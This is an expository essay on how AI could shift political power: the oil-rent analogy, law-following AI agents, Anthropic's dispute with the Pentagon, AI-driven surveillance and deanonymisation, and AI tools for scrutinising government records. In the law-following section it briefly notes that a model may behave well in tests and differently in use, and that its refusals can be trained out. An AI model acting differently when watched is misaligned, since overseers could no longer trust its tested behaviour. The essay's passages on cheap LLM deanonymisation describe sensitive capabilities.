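Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that studying such a long period as a whole obscures a change partway through. Foreign companies kept much of the oil income until governments nationalised the industry in the 1970s. From about 1980, oil wealth did seem to make a move to democracy less likely.

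I find no way to call the statistical dispute settled, but the reply would matter for AI if it is correct.

Who receives the income would then matter more than how large it is. A government that owned or heavily taxed the AI industry could become less dependent on its citizens, while companies that kept the income would become less dependent on everyone, including the government. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores a case in which human-level AI radically concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions, but treats it as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome.

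The comparison with oil is imperfect. Governments may find AI income harder to capture than oil income, because an AI company can build its next data centre abroad. But AI could also replace some of the soldiers and officials that oil-rich rulers still need. Norway was an established democracy when it struck oil in 1969 and remained one, which fits Acemoglu and Robinson's view that the effect of a shock depends on the balance of power when it arrives.

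### Building refusal into the machine

If AI takes over officials' work, developers could try to give it officials' ability to refuse. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws even when the person in charge of them orders otherwise. Such an agent would refuse a minister's order to destroy records that a court had demanded. The law would place duties on the agent without granting it the rights of a legal person, which *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) describes as the proposal's central innovation. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) calls it essential to verify that agents obey the law before entrusting them with government power.

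Using copies of one model in every office would then favour the public, since a model that reliably refused an unlawful order would refuse it in all of them at once. But it is hard to verify that a model will refuse, because it may behave well in a test and differently in use. Someone with the model's files may also be able to train the refusal out.

The law is another weak point, because a law-following agent would assist with whatever the law allowed. Anthropic told the Department of Defense that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A law-following agent would also do little against a ruler who controlled the legislature, or whose own lawyers decided what the law meant.

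Governments could also require several people to approve the most serious actions. American nuclear forces already have a two-person rule that stops anyone from handling a weapon alone. A similar rule could cover retraining a military model, switching off its logs or using it against people at home. If three approvers each had an independent 50 per cent chance of blocking an abuse, one abuse in eight would get past them. If the president could dismiss all three, they would offer little more protection than one approver. Approvals also take too long for decisions such as whether to shoot down an incoming missile.

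Somebody still has to write the rules. If a company writes them, unelected managers limit what an elected government may do, while a government that writes them alone can drop them whenever it wants. A legislature can bind both, provided it acts before the systems are in place. Early in 2026, the US government and one of its suppliers fought over who should set the limits.

### Anthropic's refusal

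Anthropic's terms for military use had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense told the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Fox News reported that the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Based on their public statements, the two sides disagreed mainly about whether a supplier may set any limits.

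Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's representatives on 24 February. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, he told them that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave them until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would label the company a supply chain risk, a category Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions, which would treat Anthropic as essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

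Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave agencies such as the department six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company.

The same day, Sam Altman, chief executive of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, announced a Pentagon contract, The Intercept (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* lists limits much like Anthropic's, ruling out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the claim about surveillance misleading at best, and The Intercept told readers not to expect any proof. If OpenAI is right, the department accepted from one company the limits it had punished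 another for demanding. But if its critics are right, Anthropic's refusal caused the department little trouble beyond having to change suppliers.

That trouble was not trivial, since the military went on using Claude in Iran after the president's order. Replacing the software took much longer than signing a new contract, which took hours. A supplier's refusal therefore has some force while its product is in use, and more if its competitors refuse too.

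Anthropic's refusal was also weaker than a soldier's. The limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the department used Claude. A soldier is present when an officer gives an unlawful order, but Anthropic might never have learned of a breach.

### What the courts and the government did next

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had applied the label under two different laws. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them in August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism, denied it a fair process and misused the supply chain law. Her ruling protected Anthropic from retaliation but gave it no right to dictate terms, and she wrote that the department was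 free to choose another supplier.

The appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached a different result under the other law. In April it refused to suspend the label, citing an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the label by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and took seriously Hegseth's warning that overly constrained models could shut down during an operation. The ruling lets the department bar Claude from its own work and from work that contractors do for it, but not from the rest of the government.

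Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges in the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions. They objected to the restrictions the company builds into Claude to stop it from performing certain tasks. The judges held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Anthropic would use such restrictions to block work the Pentagon considered authorised.

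This reasoning poses a problem for law-following AI, which also consists of restrictions that a developer builds into a model. If a model refused a task as unlawful and a department disagreed, the department could call the model a risk and buy another. Congress could prevent this by requiring every supplier to build in the same refusals. The outcome of the case may also change, since Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear it. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) judged in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

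The government kept dealing with Anthropic during the dispute. On 4 March, the day the company received formal notice of its label, a senior defence official emailed its chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. In April Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, a new model, and news outlets soon reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was starting to use it. Anthropic still had something the government wanted, and this may have given it more bargaining power than its contract terms did. But Anthropic says the label cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and other suppliers will remember that when they consider refusing.

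Engineers at AI companies can also refuse, as long as the companies need them to build the next model. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

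## The cost of watching a population

Before a government can punish its critics it has to find them, and that used to take many people. Police had to follow suspects, listen to their calls and open their letters. No government could afford enough police to do this to everyone, so even the most suspicious governments watched some people closely and most people hardly at all.

### What it cost to follow one person

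In 2012 the US Supreme Court decided a case about police who had attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and followed it for twenty-eight days. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were practical rather than legal. Long surveillance was difficult and expensive, so police rarely attempted it. In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, Bankston and Soltani (2014) estimated what US federal agents would spend to follow one person around the clock for that long.

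| Method | Cost per hour | Cost for 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars, covertly | $275 | $184,800 |
| Five agents on foot, covertly | $250 | $168,000 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS device on the suspect's car | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone company's location data (cheapest) | $0.04 | $30 |

Nearly all the cost of the older methods was wages. Agents using a beeper still had to follow the suspect in a car, two at a time, while a GPS device required agents only for the few hours it took to fit and remove it. Bankston and Soltani proposed that when a new technique makes surveillance at least ten times cheaper, courts should treat its use as violating a reasonable expectation of privacy. The law would then replace some of the protection that high costs used to provide. They admitted that the tenfold threshold was somewhat arbitrary.

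Their estimates are now out of date, and they leave out the cost of reviewing the data. Suppose an officer paid $50 an hour spends an hour a day going through one person's phone trail. Over twenty-eight days, the review costs $1,400, nearly fifty times the $30 it cost to collect the data. So even when collection had become almost free, a government still needed people to review the data.

AI now does much of the surveillance work that once needed many people. Until a few years ago, scattered location records and browsing histories were largely useless without enormous manpower to connect them, according to The Washington Times (2026). Some of the work also took rare skills. Few people can tell a writer's native language from a text in English, but language models can, according to MIT Technology Review's *How LLMs could supercharge mass surveillance in the US* (2026). Much of the data is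 also for sale. The Conversation's *US government ramps up mass surveillance with help of AI tech* (2026) explains that the US government can buy sensitive data about Americans because the rules on data it collects itself don't apply to data it buys.

### Policing with fewer officers

American police already use some AI surveillance tools. *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (Tokson, 2025) describes networks of thousands or tens of thousands of cameras in cities such as Chicago and New York. Software can search the footage for a particular car or item of clothing, or flag something unusual, such as a car outside a shop after closing time. A police department can therefore monitor a large area without paying officers to watch thousands of hours of video.

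Tokson, a law professor, sees several dangers in automated policing besides the loss of privacy. An automated force has fewer employees who might refuse orders or report abuses, and it could catch almost everyone who speeds or jaywalks. Under current American law, police could then arrest and search nearly anyone they liked. An official who wanted to silence a reporter could look for a real offence instead of inventing one, and even perfectly accurate cameras would make that easier.

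Tokson would let police search footage after somebody reports a crime, or perhaps only a serious crime, but would stop the software from generating its own crime reports. Local civilian boards could decide which crimes the systems may be used to police. These proposals would make surveillance harder again by requiring somebody's permission.

Most of Tokson's American evidence concerns the systems' capabilities rather than their effect on American politics. The most careful measurement of their political effect comes from China.

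### Facial recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) examined whether Chinese authorities buy facial recognition in response to unrest, and whether it then reduces unrest. They collected news records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. From nearly three million government contracts, they identified 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies. They then compared prefectures, the administrative areas below China's provinces, quarter by quarter.

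Unrest led agencies to buy more facial recognition technology and more high-resolution cameras. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies, purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter.

Finding out whether the purchases reduced later unrest is harder. Places with more unrest buy more facial recognition, so a simple comparison could make the technology appear to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which officials can't control but which affects whether people gather. They predicted each prefecture's unrest from weather records and from whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China on the same day. Then they checked whether the same conditions produced less unrest where security agencies already owned more facial recognition.

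A one-standard-deviation increase in facial recognition cut the effect of protest-friendly weather on protests by a quarter. Where agencies had also bought cameras, the effect fell by about half. Neither cameras alone nor AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made such a difference. The last comparison matters because prefectures that buy a lot of technology might simply be better run and have less to protest about.

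The figure of a quarter is imprecise. It narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance in one version of the analysis, but meets it once population is allowed for. Unlike the weather, the purchases weren't random, so some other difference between prefectures may explain part of the result. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI, but their study is much better evidence than a list of what cameras can do.

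A year after a police department bought facial recognition, it was hiring fewer officers, and more of the new ones worked at desks instead of on patrol. This supports the idea that AI replaces people who keep watch.

The purchases probably made later surveillance cheaper too. Companies that won a security contract after a period of unrest released about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of nearly half. They also became three times as likely to start exporting, so other governments can buy what they developed.

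### Language models as readers

The data in *AI-tocracy* end in 2020, before language models could read well enough to do a censor's job. Facial recognition lets police identify who was at a protest, while a language model can go through what people wrote to one another beforehand.

Writing in a small language once gave some protection from surveillance, because governments had few officers who could read it. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The party's AI* (2025) covers Chinese systems that use language models to monitor public opinion in minority languages. According to an interview in Global Issues' *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026), China is spreading such software through countries in its Belt and Road infrastructure programme, which lets it monitor Tibetans and Uyghurs abroad. Human Rights in China's *Digital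 Rights Report* (2026) describes profiles that estimate a person's "political risk" before they have done anything in public.

American AI companies sometimes see part of this work, because officials use their products. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* described a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who was involved in what they called "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) reports that other users, whose accounts OpenAI banned, had used the chatbot to fix code for a social media monitoring tool. They had also used it to draft promotional material explaining how the tool's findings could reach Chinese embassies and agents watching protests overseas.

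The operation that OpenAI exposed in February still relied on human staff. It appeared to involve hundreds of operators and thousands of fake accounts, according to The Week's *China could be co-opting ChatGPT to suppress dissidents*. OpenAI's investigator Ben Nimmo called such operations "resource intensive", according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). A report quoted by the personal blog andy-thoughts (2026) found that Chinese censorship still needed human reviewers because AI could not interpret satire, keep up with new idioms or understand every minority language. Better models will probably reduce all three limitations, although people will keep inventing idioms.

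Using ChatGPT was also a mistake for the operators. One of them used it as a kind of diary of covert work, which gave OpenAI a record to publish. OpenAI's models also refused some requests. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), users of accounts that probably came from China asked for insults aimed at Li Ying, a dissident known as Teacher Li, and the models refused to write personal attacks on him. An agency that runs an open-weight model on its own computers avoids both problems.

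### When the targets are rare

Even if AI makes it cheap to read what people write, the results may not be useful. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that a government searching a whole population for opponents will be overwhelmed by false alarms, because real opponents are so rare.

Suppose a government screens a million people, 100 of whom are organising against it. Its system correctly classifies 99 per cent of the organisers and 99 per cent of everyone else. It therefore flags 99 organisers, but also 9,999 of the 999,900 people who aren't organising. About 1 per cent of the 10,098 people flagged are organisers.

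The government could require stronger evidence before the system flags anyone. The system might then flag only 1,000 innocent people but catch 70 organisers instead of 99. About 7 per cent of the flags would be right, and 30 organisers would go unnoticed. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this choice the autocrat's calibration dilemma, because a strict setting misses opponents while a loose one punishes people who did not oppose the regime but may now start to.

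They also write that "No amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events." This is too strong, because processing power can be used to run a second review. If a second AI review is also 99 per cent accurate, and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, it still flags 98 of the 100 organisers but only 100 of the innocent people, so about half of the remaining flags are right. A third such review would raise that share to 99 per cent and still catch 97 of the organisers.

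But the reviews have to be independent. If the second review repeats all of the first one's mistakes, 9,999 innocent people stay on the list. Even if it repeats the first verdict in only half of the cases and judges the rest afresh, about 5,050 innocent people remain, and fewer than 2 per cent of the flags are right. If one model misreads a sarcastic post, another often will too, so new evidence about the person helps more than a second review of the same evidence.

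Anastasopoulos and Lian give two further reasons to expect mistakes that every review would share. People who know about the system change their behaviour, by using new slang or leaving their phones at home, so a model trained on last year's opponents relies on outdated signs. Local officials also tamper with the data. Beijing judges them on stability, so they may hide incidents, or exaggerate threats when their superiors want vigilance. A second model can't correct records that officials falsified before either model processed them.

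But even the first, very inaccurate list saves a government a lot of work. Suppose an officer needs an hour, at $50, to check one person properly. Checking all one million people would cost $50 million. Checking only the 10,098 whom the system flagged would cost about $505,000 and find 99 of the 100 organisers. The list is useful for choosing whom to investigate, even though about 99 in every 100 names are wrong, which makes it far too inaccurate for choosing whom to arrest.

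### Does a regime mind false alarms?

The calibration dilemma also assumes that false alarms hurt the government that raises them. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite China's health code as evidence. This app gave people a green, yellow or red status during the covid pandemic, and a red code could confine them to their homes. Some people got red codes by mistake and had no clear explanation or workable way to appeal. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. Protests against covid controls spread across the country that November, and on 7 December the government announced its biggest relaxation of the rules since the pandemic began.

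The episode shows that the Chinese government can fear a broad backlash, but it is weaker evidence about false alarms. People were protesting against lockdowns, which also confined people whose codes were correct. In Henan, officials deliberately gave red codes to a known group of people to keep them away from a protest, which took very few resources. After the relaxation, the authorities detained or put pressure on some of the lockdown protesters.

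In Iran, the targets were numerous. After the protests that began in 2022, the government installed AI cameras to detect women who broke the rules on covering their hair, but many women continued to break them. In January 2026, millions of people demonstrated in all 31 provinces, and the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. Even cameras that made no errors could fail here, because identifying a million people does not provide the means to punish them, and the government still needed men who would shoot.

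Xinjiang, the home region of the Uyghurs, suggests that some false alarms do a regime little harm. Police there use a platform that links identity cards to physical characteristics and searches for signs of instability. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* notes that the authorities have reportedly sometimes acted on uncertain, probabilistic results. A government that already treats a whole minority as suspect loses little when it detains the wrong member of it, provided the majority doesn't object.

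A mistake costs more when the victim can make somebody pay for it. The American company Flock Safety scans twenty billion vehicles a month and sends alerts to police officers. After one mistaken stop, the driver obtained a $35,000 settlement from the arresting officer, according to The Flaw's *Surveillance Technologies*. Courts made that error costly, but where a ruler has already subdued the courts and the press, the same error may have no consequences until enough victims are angry at once. The cost of false alarms therefore protects people better in countries that still have working counterweights.

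A regime can also match the punishment to the strength of the evidence. Resentment grows faster if the police arrest 9,999 innocent people than if they phone each one with a warning, and the calls may frighten many others into silence.

Fear can extend the effect of surveillance beyond what the state can actually monitor. China has over 600 million cameras, and Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* (2026) describes what happened when Lao Duan, who had failed to repay his loans, visited Beijing. A large screen at a junction displayed his face, name and identity number and called him untrustworthy. People who see such a screen may assume that the state notices everything. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is looking. They think visible mistakes can end this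 belief, partly because people learn from them that obedience won't keep them safe. That is plausible, but people who stop believing in the cameras still have to decide whether to be the first to protest.

### Sources, reporters and organisers

Rare targets are hard to find only when the government has to search everybody. Suppose a document leaks from a ministry where 200 people had access to it. The same 99 per cent accurate test would almost certainly flag the leaker and about two colleagues. One flag in three would be correct, compared with one in a hundred when the government screened a million people. A second, independent review would raise the share of correct flags to 98 per cent.

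Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works well when the state already has a suspect. Reporters and organisers are often suspects already, because much of their work is public. In 2019 the Moscow metro's surveillance system identified Nikolay Glukhin, who had held a one-man demonstration. He won his case at the European Court of Human Rights in 2023, but Russia had stopped recognising the court's authority in 2022.

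Anonymity gives critics some protection, but several studies in 2026 found that this protection is weakening. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined 24 partly redacted interviews with scientists about their work and traced 6 to specific publications. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, correctly identified 226 of 338 people from online profiles without names, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. About nine in ten of the identifications they made were right. These people were easier to identify than most because they had not been hiding. A skilled investigator could have found many of them, but might have needed hours for each, so until recently only important targets were worth the trouble.

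By November, the best models often needed only a single text to identify its author. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews of scientific papers. The model named the right author for 55 per cent. It also gave the right username for 31 per cent of recent comments on the forum Reddit, against 17 per cent for a Claude model released less than two months earlier. When Fable 5.2 reported confidence of 25 per cent or more, it was right 87 per cent of the time. Someone who acted only on those answers would accuse far fewer innocent people than the overall error rate suggests.

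The danger is greatest for people who have published a lot. The older Claude model in the same study identified none of the unknown writers behind 91 stories. In April the journalist Kelsey Piper had found that another version recognised her from unpublished drafts, but Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reported that it could not identify people with no published writing under their real names. A columnist who writes anonymously about the government is therefore more exposed than a clerk who has never published anything. The clerk's ministry, though, can compare an anonymous text with years of memos and emails from a short list of suspects.

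Reporters can use the same models to find out which official is behind an anonymous account, but their sources have more to lose from being exposed. If a newspaper exposes an official, the minister may approve of the work and let them keep the job, while a source whom the ministry exposes will probably be fired and may go to prison.

Some precautions still help. Desai and colleagues found that having an AI rewrite a text only partly hides its author, and that deleting old posts does not remove them from models that have already learned from them. A newspaper can summarise a leaked memo instead of printing it, but then readers can't check the wording. The interview in Global Issues recommends keeping few digital records and discussing sensitive matters face to face, though it says this offers little protection in Xinjiang. Such precautions also take time, so a reporter who has to travel to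 every meeting will meet fewer sources, and an organiser who stays off the phone will reach fewer people. Some sources will decide that the risk is too high and never get in touch, and the reporter won't know which stories were missed.

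## The cost of understanding what the powerful do

Reporters don't always need a secret source, because governments publish a great deal about what they do. But much of it is too long or too technical for outsiders to follow. A judge or a member of parliament may have every document in a case and still be unable to tell whether the decision was sound.

### When experts outgrow their overseers

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* traces the problem in the United States to the railways. State legislatures and courts could not work out fair freight rates, so in 1887 Congress created a commission of specialists to regulate the industry. Outsiders then had trouble judging the specialists. Caputo calls this the "capability-accountability trap": a government needs expertise to handle complicated problems, but the expertise makes it harder to control. During the Supreme Court's deliberations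 on an air-pollution case in the 1980s, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

Scrutability links capability and accountability. It is how easily outsiders can understand an official decision and tell who is responsible for it. Responsibility can become clearer without decisions becoming easier to understand. In June 2026, for example, the Supreme Court overruled a ninety-year-old precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Voters can now see more easily who answers for an agency, but they are no better able to judge its science.

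Overseers who can't judge the substance of a decision tend to check the procedure instead. American agencies have to publish a draft rule, invite comments, answer the serious objections and keep a record for the courts. These duties have accumulated until the procedure itself is hard to follow. Changing one number, the national limit on fine particles in the air, took three years and drew 700,000 comments. The explanation, which by law should be concise, ran to 200 pages. Reading all the comments at two minutes each would take one person more than eleven years of full-time work. Agencies that receive this many comments prioritise those from organisations that might sue.

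Caputo argues that AI could make government decisions easier to understand. A congressional aide could use a model to find out which assumptions an agency's conclusion rests on, such as the money value it puts on a life saved, and how different assumptions would change the conclusion. Someone whose disability claim has failed could use one to find out exactly what evidence was missing. AI can't settle how much a country should pay for cleaner air, since that is a political choice.

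Some of this help would come from the agency under scrutiny. Caputo imagines agencies running chatbots that explain their own proposals, and concedes that an agency could make its chatbot stress the benefits and play down the drawbacks. Independent reviewers could check a sample of the answers for this bias. Overseers would be safer still if they ran their own model on the agency's documents.

### What a court could check

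Agencies' own use of AI creates a further difficulty, because a model can produce a plausible reason for refusing a claim even if that reason had little to do with the refusal. Caputo proposes three legal changes to deal with this.

Agencies would have to keep a "Model and System Dossier" on each AI system they rely on for rules or individual decisions. It would record what the system is for, what data it was trained on, how often it makes mistakes and for whom, which official is responsible and how the system has changed. A claimant who suspected the software mishandled claims from people with a rare illness could ask a court to check whether the agency had tested for that.

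A "material-model-change trigger" would cover software updates. Suppose a new version raises the share of disability claims refused from 30 to 40 per cent. The written rule is the same, but in practice the agency has changed it. Caputo would require the agency to announce the change, explain its expected effects and update the dossier. A court could then compare how the old and new versions decide the same test cases.

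Under "deference to audit", judges would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the system had passed audits that met a set standard. They would check that the audits took place and covered the right things, and leave examining the software to the auditors. Someone with evidence of a specific flaw, such as a bias the auditors missed, could still win their case.

How well this last change works depends on the auditors. Caputo suggests using units inside the agencies, inspectors general, and the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. But inspectors general belong to the executive branch, and President Trump dismissed about seventeen of them in January 2025. Because the president can dismiss them, a court that defers to their audits may in effect be deferring to him.

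The plan also needs audits to stay cheap. In a hypothetical case where an audit costs $1 million and the system decides a million claims a year, auditing adds $1 to the cost of each claim. Doubling the number of claims would halve that cost. But if the agency changed its model every month and each version needed a new audit, auditing a million claims a year would cost $12 per claim. Caputo accepts that if auditing costs rise in step with the systems' complexity, the dossier will be one more layer of paperwork.

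### Searching the Epstein files

Caputo's proposals have not been put into practice, but newsrooms have already used AI on a large collection of government records. On 30 January 2026 the US Department of Justice released about three million pages on Jeffrey Epstein, a financier with many powerful friends. He died in jail in 2019 while facing federal sex-trafficking charges. Reading the pages at one a minute would take 50,000 hours, or about a year's work for each of the roughly 24 New York Times journalists then going through them. After two weeks they had reviewed about 3 per cent, according to The Root's *What NYT Journalists Are Finding in The Epstein Files*.

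The Times therefore built an AI agent, described in *Epstein Files Engine* (Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues, 2026). A reporter asks a question in plain English, such as what the files contain about a certain banker. A language model turns the question into database queries and runs them on the files, the newspaper's archive and other outlets' headlines about Epstein. It then writes a report that cites the documents and separates what is new from what is already published. Between February and mid-June, more than 100 journalists asked the agent 4,500 questions. About 60 answers became detailed reports on particular people, and at least 20 of those reports contributed to published stories.

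Amateurs also built tools, at far lower cost. According to Fast Company's *'Jwiki' is Wikipedia for all things Epstein files*, two technologists used Google's Gemini model to build Jmail, which presents an earlier batch of Epstein's emails in an imitation of a Gmail inbox. They had a first version after one night. Jmail has reported 25 million visitors since the January release, according to the Reuters Institute, which interviewed journalists at five news organisations.

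A BBC listener made one of the most consequential finds by going through the files herself. She searched for initials, shortened names and places, and found an email suggesting that Andrew Mountbatten-Windsor, the former Prince Andrew, had shared confidential documents with Epstein while serving as a British trade envoy. She tipped off the BBC, and in February police arrested Mountbatten-Windsor on suspicion of misconduct in public office. It helped that she had a good idea of what to look for. Kirsten Danis, who edits investigations at the Times, told the Reuters Institute that the hard part was finding things nobody knew to search for.

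### What people still had to check

The Times told its reporters not to trust the Engine's statistics, to treat its reports as fallible, and to check every finding against the original documents and add their own reporting. Nguyen and colleagues write that most leads did not hold up when they did.

The software for spotting duplicates shows how an error can stay out of sight. The department had released many pages more than once, so the Times compared pages by their text and by their appearance. For pages with both, it gave each pair a text similarity t and a visual similarity v, neither of them above 1, and treated the two as duplicates when

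(t + v + 1) / 3 ≥ 0.92.

Two copies of one form, filled in for different people, might score 0.9 for text and 0.95 for appearance. Their overall score would be 0.95, so the software would wrongly mark them as duplicates.

Nguyen and colleagues later checked 400 pairs by hand. They estimated that the software had caught 86 per cent of the real duplicates, but that only 28 per cent of the pairs it flagged were duplicates. It flagged about 630,000 pages, so roughly 450,000 of the flags were wrong. They print a sample query that excludes flagged pages from the Engine's search for new material. A reporter who relied on such a query could have missed an important page. Still, some near-matches were useful. Where the department had released a page twice with different passages blacked out, comparing the copies could reveal a name hidden in one of them.

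Mistakes in the answers are easier to catch, though they can be subtle. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, gave three AI tools up to 300 documents on the American legal fight over TikTok and asked the kind of questions a reporter might. Of 40 answers, 12 contained something the documents did not support. The tools rarely invented names or numbers, but more often overstated, for instance by presenting a senator's opinion as an established fact. Better tools have replaced these ones from the summer of 2025, but the type of error still matters. In a story about Epstein, writing "he visited" instead of "an email says he visited" could lose a newspaper a libel case.

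NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites a source for its claims, made such errors in 13 per cent of its answers, against 40 per cent for each of the other two. Citations helped, but the answers still needed checking. In *How You Can Use AI to Investigate Epstein*, Glenn Kessler, a former fact-checker at The Washington Post, recommends a tool from a company he works with and writes that it avoids the risk of hallucinations because it relies only on real documents. He is too confident, since NotebookLM made errors while working from real documents too.

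Checking also requires records from outside the files. To confirm a meeting that an email mentions, a reporter may need flight logs or other public records, and checking even one email can take days. This limits how much a newsroom gains from faster searching. Suppose it has 1,000 hours for checking and each lead takes 20. It can check 50 leads, whether the software returns 60 or 6,000. If a third hold up, it gets about 17 stories. Better leads would help more than a longer list, because the newsroom would get 25 stories if half held up.

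Claims about a large group take less work to verify than claims about one person. To investigate sexualised images made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, New York Times journalists collected 525,000 images from the social network X. They used two image-recognition models to estimate that at least 41 per cent of posts contained sexualised images of women, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *The New York Times's A.I. Toolkit for Investigative Journalism*. Checking a random sample of 400 such images by hand is enough to estimate the models' error rate to within about five percentage points. Sampling can't verify an accusation against one banker, because a model that is right about most bankers may be wrong about this one.

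Some newsrooms can't send their documents to the best AI models. In *How to easily dig through the Epstein files yourself*, the independent reporter Micah Lee recommends Google's Pinpoint for those files because they are public, but warns against uploading private material to it, since that gives Google a copy. A newsroom with a leak can instead run a small model on its own computers. *On-Premise AI for the Newsroom* (2025) found that such models could cite documents accurately, but that how often they made things up varied dramatically between models and between document collections. Reporters may therefore need to check AI output most carefully when they are working with their most sensitive documents.

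### Who else gets hurt

Making records easier to read with AI also exposes people who have no power. Five women who survived Epstein's abuse are suing the government for publishing their names, photographs and home addresses. They allege that the government exposed about 100 victims, and that AI tools from Google and xAI kept repeating personal details after it had removed much of the material. IBTimes UK's *Judge Allows Epstein Survivors' Privacy Lawsuit to Proceed* reports that in November a judge let their claim against the government go ahead without deciding whether it was true.

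Fakes spread alongside the real documents, including videos that supposedly showed AI removing the black bars from censored pages. The Times scanned every page for recoverable hidden text and found none, according to Al Jazeera's Arabic site. An AI model had made up the names in the videos. Disproving the videos took engineers' time that could have gone into reading the files.

Careful reading can also clear people. Fortune (2026), citing the Associated Press's review, reported that the released documents help explain why investigators closed the case without charging anyone else. A counterweight that could only find reasons to accuse would do a lot of harm.

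### Laws, contracts and war footage

Legislatures monitor agencies partly by requiring regular reports, but some have lost track of which reports they required. Researchers at Stanford's RegLab built an AI tool that searched 500 million words of law from all 50 US states for these reporting duties. A person reading 250 words a minute would need almost seventeen years of full-time work to read that much text. In California, agencies may never have completed 30 per cent of the reports they still owe, according to Stanford HAI's *How AI is Helping States Cut Through Decades of Red Tape* (2026).

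The researchers tested the tool with San Francisco's city attorney and compared its California results with the legislature's own list. Stanford HAI gives no error rate. A duty the tool listed by mistake would waste a few minutes of an official's time, but one it missed might stay forgotten.

Governments have mostly used the results to cut reports, and they have some good reasons. One report took 3,500 staff hours and cost more than $870,000. Reading all of Maryland's reports could take up to 14 weeks, which is longer than the legislature's 13-week session. But Maryland's agencies helped to pick the 20 per cent of reports that the state might drop or merge, and an agency has a motive to pick the report that embarrasses it. AI also weakens the argument that nobody has time to read the reports, because a legislature could have a model read them all and flag the strange ones before it decides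 which to abolish.

Consumer groups face a similar mass of text in websites' terms of service. European law lets these groups challenge unfair terms, but hardly anyone reads the contracts. CLAUDETTE, a project that began at the European University Institute, trained software to find suspect clauses, such as one that lets a company change the contract whenever it likes. In 2019, Marco Lippi and colleagues reported testing it on 50 contracts with about 12,000 sentences, of which lawyers had marked roughly 1,000 as potentially unfair. The software found about four in five of those, and about four in five of its warnings were right. A lawyer who read only the flagged sentences would read about 1,000 instead of 12,000, but would miss around 200 potentially unfair ones.

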